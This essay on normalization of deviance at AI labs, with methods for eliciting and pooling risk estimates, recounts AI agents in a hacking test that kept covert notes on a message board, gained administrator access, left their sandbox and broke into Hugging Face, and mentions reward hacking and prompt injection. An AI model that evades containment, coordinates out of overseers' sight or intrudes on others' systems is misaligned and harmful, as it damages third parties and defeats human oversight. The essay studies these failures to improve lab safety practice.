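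In another experiment, participants drove a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

The near misses seem to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing the number they gave for it. Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40%, though it would be reasonable to doubt that figure after several safe drives. With a 40% risk each time, a rover has only a 22% chance of surviving three storms, so surviving all three suggests the risk may be lower.

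If the same is true at a lab, asking staff for probabilities will not always reveal normalization. An engineer could keep saying that a test has a 5% chance of causing an intrusion while growing steadily more willing to run it. The lab would need to track which tests its staff approve as well as the probabilities they give. The spacecraft choices were hypothetical, though, so the effect may be smaller where people face real consequences.

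The way someone describes a near miss also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people took fewer precautions after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur. When they could see how close it had come to harming them, the effect disappeared or reversed. An incident report that ends with "no customer data affected" encourages readers to see a disaster that did not occur, while stating how many safeguards were still working when the agent stopped helps them see how close it came to causing harm.

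### Trust in AI models, and rules that deserve to be relaxed

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies selling AI products treat model output as reliable when nobody has shown that it is. Models may not follow instructions consistently, especially under prompt injection, yet companies let them take actions with real consequences. In the passages Willison quotes, Rehberger writes that this usually goes well, and that over time organisations become less careful or skip human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'"

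Rehberger's main point is that companies confuse the absence of a successful attack with strong security. If an AI assistant has read 10,000 emails and none contained an attack, the company has learned almost nothing about how the assistant will respond to one. The shuttle's 24 flights were weak evidence of safety, but each did test the O-rings.

The essay is an argument by analogy, and the quoted passages do not show how often companies have removed a safeguard for this reason. Willison had been worrying about the same problem and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face seven months later partly supports both writers' concerns. But Rehberger was mainly worried about attackers who manipulate models, and OpenAI's agents broke in without an attacker manipulating them.

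Organisations also relax rules because they have learned something, as American regulators did with twin-engine airliners. For decades, these planes had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport in case an engine failed. Regulators began to allow approved airlines 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. They required evidence of how often engines shut down in flight, rather than relying only on the absence of crashes into the ocean. For the longest routes, the rate had to be around 1 shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Shutdowns are much more common than crashes, so regulators could measure the rate and tighten the limits again if it rose.

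Joint damage gave NASA a similar measure, but NASA relaxed its standard as the damage became more common. Of the eight flights before February 1984 whose boosters it recovered, one had damage in the joints between segments, compared with six of the next 15. A lab that wants to relax a rule can check whether the behavior the rule guards against has become less common. If agents used to attempt to leave their sandbox once in 500 runs and now attempt it once in 50,000, the lab has some evidence for relaxing the rule. Relaxing it because the attempts haven't caused harm yet would repeat NASA's mistake.

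OpenAI also says it learns from failure, a method it calls iterative deployment. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and criticised this approach in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. Under this argument, labs can still learn by trial and error, but only from errors that they and everyone else can withstand.

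### From 26 May to 20 July at OpenAI

The series of judgments that OpenAI's staff made before the Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of whether Vaughan's idea applies to AI labs. The first known warning came from inside the company months earlier. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the opening of a New York Times investigation, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no further security measures followed.

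The second warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since 12 May. OpenAI does not say in its technical report which team saw this, whom it told or what it decided.

The third warning was the scanning alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. By then responders had seen that the agents were using a message board and a shared service to reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before, but OpenAI's account suggests that responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

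The alert did come from a test, as the explanation said. But agents in a hacking test will scan a network whether or not they are contained, so the explanation did not show that they were contained. Similarly, the hole in the O-ring putty was a true explanation that made people less curious about what else might be wrong.

The agents' activity became so heavy that the shared service failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found the deeper compromise. This time they acted quickly: they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

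The repair may have seemed to work, since three attempts to reach the internet failed on 6 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI had trained some of its agents while the earlier message board existed, and fixing the software could not remove what they had learned. On 8 July, agents from that group set up a new board. An alignment researcher who knew about the earlier board might have predicted this, but a security engineer who had heard only about a software flaw would have had little reason to.

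The agents left their test environment on 8 July and then broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not detect any of this while it was happening.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, but at first they saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The link emerged on 20 July, eight weeks after the sighting in May, when OpenAI contacted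 Hugging Face about stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

OpenAI has since said that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company focused such monitoring more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the case as mainly a failure to respond. Slow response was part of the problem, but the people who received the alert on 27 June also did not think it was serious. Better monitoring would have helped only if the people who received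 its alerts took them seriously.

Hindsight can make it easy to judge the on-call staff unfairly. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, correctly reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, but readers now know which signs mattered. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. Responders at a large lab may handle many alerts that turn out not to matter, and OpenAI has not published how many. OpenAI's own wording reflects some uncertainty about how much blame is due. In its 26 August summary, the company conceded that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the full technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could".

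### Normalization or scattered information?

One explanation for these events is that staff had come to see misbehaviour by agents as normal. Another is that each team had part of the evidence and nobody combined it. These explanations call for different remedies, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose the chance of a serious problem starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99 (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Three independent clues should each multiply the odds by five. A team that knows of one clue should reach odds of 5 to 99, or about 5%. Someone who knows of all three should reach 125 to 99, or about 56%. If three teams each hold a different clue, a shared log would raise each team's estimate from about 5% to about 56%, which calls for an urgent response.

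Suppose that everyone sees all three clues but has grown so used to them that each multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 3.4 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A shared log would not help these people, because they would read every entry without becoming concerned. They would need someone who is not used to the clues, or a threshold for stopping set in advance.

The strongest evidence for normalization is the advice of 27 June. The responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but the on-call staff still thought the run could continue. Cheating by models was also familiar. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects all the leading language models, and notes that a clever shortcut can sometimes be what it wants from an agent. Someone who has seen models cheat many times could easily see a message board as just another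 example of cheating.

OpenAI has also attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But much the same combination had appeared in training in May, when agents that could not complete their tasks kept looking for workarounds and began leaving notes. OpenAI may not have known this until it investigated. Even so, calling the combination rare resembles the local explanations at NASA, because it makes a recurring problem sound like an accident.

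Other facts fit normalization less well. NASA's engineers worked on the same joints for years and wrote down why they accepted each new kind of damage. Apart from the two employees' earlier emails, the known warnings at OpenAI all came between 26 May and 5 July, and they may have gone to different people. None of the published documents shows anyone deciding to tolerate more misbehaviour than before. Staff took the compromised service offline the day they discovered the problem. They would probably have been slower if they had come to regard intrusions by agents as normal.

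Scattered information is a better explanation for the restart on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, and may not have heard about the internet access in May either. With both facts, they might have realised that the agents would look for another way out. But scattered information doesn't fully account for 27 June, when the responders had two important facts. It is also odd that the leaders of incident response did not know on 5 July what incident responders had found eight days earlier. Information seems to have been lost between responders and their leaders, as well as between teams.

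Both explanations could apply to OpenAI, and they can reinforce each other. People report what strikes them as unusual, and groups tend to discuss what their members already know. If the responders saw the message board as an ordinary trick, they had little reason to mention it to their leaders, who then had no chance to correct them. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where layers of management and divisions between specialists kept people from learning things that nobody had deliberately hidden. She called this structural secrecy and made it part of her explanation of how deviance becomes normal.

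Schedule pressure is a third possibility. The executives who answered the two employees had just heard about the risk from them and did not call it normal, but they gave priority to the release date. This resembles the commission's explanation of the Challenger launch more than Vaughan's. A deadline could also explain why OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding the compromise, though the company hasn't given its reasons.

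The evidence for this explanation comes from employees who spoke anonymously and from messages that reporters saw. People with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, so the pattern may look stronger than it is. Business Standard also reports that independent security researchers found other flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first disregarded. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, and acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

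None of this is evidence that security staff are always the more worried group. The on-call responders who advised on 27 June that the test could continue were responding to a security alert, so they were probably security staff. The two employees who warned the executives could have been security staff, ML engineers or alignment researchers, since the published accounts don't give their jobs.

### What nobody outside OpenAI has examined

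OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June in a single sentence. It does not say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, how likely they considered an escape, or whether anyone senior reviewed their advice. It also does not say who approved the restart on 7 July or what other options they considered. In August the company said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing. Its plans include clearer decision rights (written rules on who may pause, approve or restart an activity).

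METR's investigation was not designed to fill these gaps. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied how the agents behaved and reasoned. OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation.

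This scope leaves out most of the human judgments. The sighting in May came before the period covered. The advice of 27 June and the restart fell within it, but METR had agreed to answer seven questions about the agents, not about the staff. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account and some anonymous interviews to explain why its staff let the tests continue.

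METR is open about these limits. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR writes that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its judgments about drafting and redaction. This concern is reasonable, since OpenAI did not have to let METR in. But a lab that chooses which questions outsiders may ask can exclude questions about its own decisions.

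A few ordinary records could largely settle which explanation is right. If the note that closed the alert of 27 June cites earlier alerts that came to nothing, that would suggest normalization. If the responders did not know about the internet access in May and say they would have stopped the run had they known, scattered information would be the better explanation. A message about a release date would suggest schedule pressure. Records of how long responders spent on each alert from a hacking test during the spring would also help, because a steady decline would closely resemble what Vaughan found at NASA.

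## How to collect estimates that can be compared

Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, some staff knew about the agents' message board, but some leaders didn't. If both groups had estimated the chance of another breakout, they would have relied on different facts, and averaging their estimates would have hidden why they differed. Elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts, can reveal such differences. A lab could run the version described here in a few days, with six to ten people, before a risky test or a release.

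### Fixing the event and splitting it into stages

The lab first appoints a facilitator who has no stake in the decision. People can read even a careful question differently, so the facilitator gives everyone a few borderline cases and asks whether each would count. The question set out earlier was about an agent gaining unauthorised access to a system outside its sandbox during 10,000 coding runs. Borderline cases for it might include an agent that guesses a password and logs out at once, or one that reads a file a colleague had shared by mistake. If people disagree about these cases, the facilitator rewrites the question before anyone gives a number.

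The facilitator then splits the event into stages. The estimates below are invented.

| Stage | Security engineer | ML engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent tries to leave the sandbox | 80% | 50% |
| An agent gets out, if any try | 50% | 1% |
| An agent gains access to another system before anyone stops it, if any get out | 50% | 40% |
| All three | 20% | 0.2% |

These two people's overall estimates differ by a factor of 100, and their estimates for the second stage differ by a factor of 50, so they disagree mainly about how strong the sandbox is. The lab would probably learn more by having specialists attack the sandbox for a week than by holding another meeting about the overall estimate.

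People estimating each stage have to assume that the earlier ones have happened. An agent that has escaped the sandbox is probably more capable than a typical agent, so an estimate based on a typical one would be too low.

Splitting an event into parts can also make people overlook any part that is left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major causes and should have attributed 47% to that category, but they attributed only 14%. The facilitator can reduce this error by asking everyone to list possible routes privately before drawing up the stages, and by also asking for the probability of the whole event. If someone's stages multiply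 to 0.2% but their direct answer is 3%, they may be thinking of a route that the stages don't cover.

### Private estimates, with ranges and reasons

Everyone answers alone at first, because people who hear others' estimates tend to move towards the first one they hear or the most senior person's. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions several times. Students who saw one another's answers between rounds moved closer together and grew more confident, with little gain in accuracy. A lab that collected its estimates in an open meeting could see the same convergence and mistake it for evidence that the estimates were accurate.

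Each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess often set their range too close to it. For quantities, such as the number of escape attempts in three months, they also say how confident they are that the true value lies in their range. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) found that adding this step made experts' ranges less overconfident.

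A range for a probability shows how much of the estimate depends on things the person doesn't know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and two sides don't, but you can't tell about the other three. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could, so two colleagues with the same information might report very different numbers. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends stating both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. A single best guess requires a further assumption. For example, if each unknown side has a star with probability one half, the best guess is 2.5/6, or about 42%.

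People should also give reasons for their estimates. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a blog post, gives the example of a March 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. The paper's outside forecasters disagreed substantially about every hypothetical case, but the paper listed only a few of their points of disagreement. At a lab, each person can write down the facts that most affected their estimate, where they learned them, and what would change their mind.

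### Facts that only one person knows

Groups are bad at using information that only one member has. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In another version, each student's sheet listed all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with different good points on different sheets. Together, the four students still had all the information, but only 24% of these groups chose A.

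Chance alone can produce much of this effect. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know will come up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%,

while a fact that only one person knows will come up 30% of the time.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups that had to piece together scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all of it. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether people talked face to face or by computer, so moving the meeting to a chat channel won't solve the problem. The disadvantage is probably smaller at a lab, because the experimenters arranged the facts so that each person's share pointed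 to the wrong answer.

The facilitator can counter the problem by merging everyone's facts into one unsigned list that shows how many people listed each one. The discussion then starts with the facts that only one person listed. At OpenAI in early July, one such entry might have read "agents have used a shared service as a message board (1 of 8)". But this works only if someone who knows about the message board is in the group and thinks it is worth listing. The facilitator should therefore ask directly for recent anomalies, including any that people consider explained.

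Leaving out names makes it harder for people to defer to a manager or dismiss another team. In a small group, though, a reason that cites intrusion logs will identify the only security engineer. Including three or four people from each profession makes authorship harder to guess, and the lab is less likely to mistake one person's caution for a difference between professions.

### Revising in private and keeping the dissent

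After the discussion, everyone answers again in private and notes which fact or argument changed their estimate, if any did. The lab keeps both sets of answers. If estimates converge and people cite facts they hadn't known, the discussion probably helped, but if estimates converge without anyone citing a new fact or argument, some people may have given in.

Whoever makes the decision should see every final estimate and the reasons for it, whatever formula the lab uses to combine the numbers. If seven people say 1% and one says 30%, the average is 4.6%, which nobody estimated, and the median is 1%, the same as if all eight had agreed. Reading the reasons can help the decision-maker tell whether the eighth person is mistaken or, for example, is the only one who has read the logs.

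### Delphi, IDEA and the seismic hazard procedure

Three established procedures use most of these steps, but they differ in how experts interact and in what they try to produce.

| | Delphi method | IDEA protocol | Seismic hazard procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How experts interact | In writing and anonymously, over several rounds | In a discussion between two private rounds | In workshops where some defend models and others question them |
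| What they estimate | Their own view | Their own view | The range of views that the evidence can support |
| What the organisers want | Often consensus | Better-informed estimates, with or without agreement | A distribution that covers the defensible views |
| Main weakness | Experts may converge without learning much | Much depends on the facilitator | It is slow, and someone must decide what counts as defensible |

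Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes asking seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the final answers were closer to the truth. In studies where researchers could check accuracy, Delphi has a fairly good record. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in two.

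The procedure described above is close to the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which ecologists and risk analysts in Australia developed. The discussion lets experts clear up differences in how they read the question, which is slow to do through written comments alone.

The seismic procedure arose because two large studies in the 1980s produced very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same American nuclear plants. In response, regulators and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. It recommended separate roles for proponents, who argue for a particular model, and evaluators, who weigh all the models, including those they would not choose. A review panel then checks whether the evaluators have left out a defensible view.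 The procedure has four levels of effort, and the most demanding can take years.

IDEA is the best fit for most tests at a lab because it is quick and does not reward agreement. For a larger decision, such as resuming a major training run, the lab could borrow the seismic roles. An ML engineer acting as an evaluator would have to give some weight to the security engineer's account of how an agent might escape, or explain why it deserved none. If only the lab's own managers decide which accounts are defensible, they may exclude one that would delay a release, which is a good reason to put outsiders on the review panel.

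### Two expert panels on AI risk

The largest application of these methods to AI so far is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which ran from September to November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and again assuming they would add "pragmatic" ones. In later rounds, they saw a chart of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

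If nobody added safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average fell from 21.5% to 12% with pragmatic safeguards. For AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, it fell from about 17% to 9%.

These averages combine answers to somewhat different questions. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 20% may have imagined different disasters. The published scale also doesn't specify whether losses from separate incidents should be added together over the five years. One participant thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the annual cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion, a rate that would reach the catastrophic threshold in five years without any single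 disaster. Another asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" safeguards brief, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

The paper does not report how much people changed their answers between rounds, so it can't show whether the Delphi feedback helped. To save effort, the survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made leaving them unchanged the easiest choice. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) notes that anonymous collection limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity protects people from their colleagues' disapproval, but they can still slant their answers to suit their employer.

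Nor does the study compare AI labs with other employers. Of the 227 participants whose type of organisation it lists, nine worked for frontier AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, lets readers browse the results by the sectors and groups that AI might harm, but not by where the respondents worked. The researchers have released their data, although nine people are too few for a useful comparison. About 44% of participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, which would be about four of the nine. The published interval for that risk implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. An average of four people would then have a margin of error of about

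1.96 × 27/√4 ≈ 26 points,

which is larger than the 21.5% average itself.

The other study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), splits risks into parts much more thoroughly. It models nine kinds of cyberattack in which people use AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attacker attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. They answered twice, and between the two rounds they discussed their main disagreements with a facilitator.

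The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Two experts who differ by a factor of three on each of four parts can end up a factor of 81 apart when the parts are multiplied together. Estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable AI. The experts differed widely in how confident they were about judging their own uncertainty.

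Murray and colleagues also used AI models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the human ones, but their figures for quantities were often much lower, which made their estimate of total risk lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. Nobody has shown which panel was more accurate. But a lab would be unwise to replace its staff with a simulated panel, because the panel would lack information about an anomaly that only one employee had seen.

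According to the models, the AI of the time already increased the risk from seven of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their human panel consisted entirely of cybersecurity experts, so we can't tell from it whether ML engineers would have given different answers.

### What discussion achieves

Discussion should help most when people know different things, and it seems to change few minds when they know much the same things but interpret them differently. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022 and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. At the end, the median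 AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Some of the same researchers tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read about, forecast and debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

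The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. The team's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

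The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But the researchers calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's servers, which resembles the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics said would sway them, though it doesn't settle this question.

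The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group's were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. A lab that answered only one profession's questions might therefore leave the other's estimates unchanged.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Part of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous therefore comes from the 2100 deadline.

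The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so colleagues at a lab might well change their estimates more. Scholars who settle disputes by doing research together seem more flexible. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. A lab can run experiments too. Unlike a debate about the year 2100, attacking the sandbox would give its security staff and ML engineers new evidence on the second stage in the table above.

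The tournament's early forecasts give some indication of who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. So the experts, who worried more about AI, also predicted better how fast it would improve.

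That doesn't make their estimates of extinction right. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they saw. Combining forecasts was more useful than looking for the best forecaster. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

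## How to combine conflicting probabilities

Suppose a lab's security staff think an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into another system during an upcoming test, and its ML engineers think the chance is 1%. The lab forbids any test with more than a 10% chance of such a break-in. To apply this rule, it needs an opinion pool, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one, but the two best-known pools lead to opposite decisions.

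### Averaging the probabilities or the odds

The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

(20% + 1%) / 2 = 10.5%.

The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% has odds of 20/80, or 0.25, and a probability of 1% has odds of 1/99, or about 0.0101. The pooled odds are

√(0.25 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.050,

which is a probability of about 4.8%. The lab would cancel the test under the first formula and run it under the second. Anyone who has seen both estimates could therefore get the decision they want by choosing the formula, so the lab should choose one before it collects any numbers. It should also decide beforehand whether to give equal weight to people or to professions. With two security engineers and six ML engineers on the panel, averaging over people lowers the linear pool from 10.5% to 5.75%.

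The linear pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back to at least 1961, gives the same total however you divide the event. Suppose the security staff's 20% consists of 10% for a break-in at the lab and 10% for one at another company, while the ML engineers' 1% consists of 0.9% and 0.1%. The averages are 5.45% and 5.05%, which again add up to 10.5%. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2% and 1.1%, a total of 4.3% instead of the 4.8% it gives for the undivided event.

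The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that, with this pool, people get the same answer whether they combine their estimates before or after updating. Suppose an alert multiplies everyone's odds by five. The logarithmic pool rises to 20% in either order. The linear pool rises to 30% if each group updates before the lab averages, but to 37% if the lab averages first.

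The formulas differ most in how they treat very low estimates. In this table, the security staff stay at 20% while the ML engineers become more confident.

| ML engineers' estimate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10.005% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |

The linear pool barely changes when an expert lowers an already small probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as an advantage of the logarithmic pool that it gives real weight to experts' low probabilities. This is an advantage only if the experts can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. As shown earlier, 3,000 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so a lab's pooled estimate could depend on a distinction nobody has evidence for.

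The last row is more worrying. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool, meaning that no single member can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. For a lab estimating the chance of a disaster, this is an advantage, because a veto would let one overconfident engineer override everyone else's warnings.

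The logarithmic pool has performed very well on real-world data, according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022). But good performance on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the pool will work well for rare disasters, where one very low estimate can dominate the result.

### Combining independent evidence

Neither average is right in every situation, because the correct formula depends on what the numbers represent. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions under which each common formula gives the true probability. The linear pool is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. If the security staff's account of the sandbox and the ML engineers' account each have a 50% chance of being the true one, the probability of a break-in is 10.5%.

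If the two groups were considering different routes to a break-in, the lab should calculate the chance that at least one route works instead of averaging the estimates. Suppose the security staff's 20% covers only flaws in the network and the ML engineers' 1% covers only leaked passwords. If the routes are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or 20.8%.

Often, though, both groups are estimating the same thing from different evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the answer, provided that both groups started from the same estimate (the prior), that each updated correctly, and that their pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a break-in will happen. The lab multiplies the two groups' odds and divides by the prior odds:

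combined odds = security odds × ML odds / prior odds.

A lab that multiplies the two groups' odds has to divide the result by the prior odds, because both groups' odds already include the prior and multiplying them counts it twice. If the prior was 1%, the security staff's 20% and the ML engineers' 1% give combined odds of 0.25 × (1/99) / (1/99) = 0.25, a probability of 20%. The combined estimate matches the security staff's because the ML engineers' evidence didn't move them from the prior.

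The answer is very sensitive to the prior.

| Prior | Combined probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25% |

Suppose the security staff estimate a 20% risk and the ML engineers estimate 1%. If both groups started from a prior of 0.1%, both have found evidence that raises the risk, and the combined probability is higher than either estimate. If they started from 20%, the security staff's evidence has left their estimate unchanged, while the ML engineers have found good reasons for reassurance. A lab that multiplies the two groups' odds but forgets to divide by the prior odds will get 0.25%, which is correct only if the prior was 50%. An equally weighted logarithmic pool agrees with Bayes' rule only when the prior is 4.8%.

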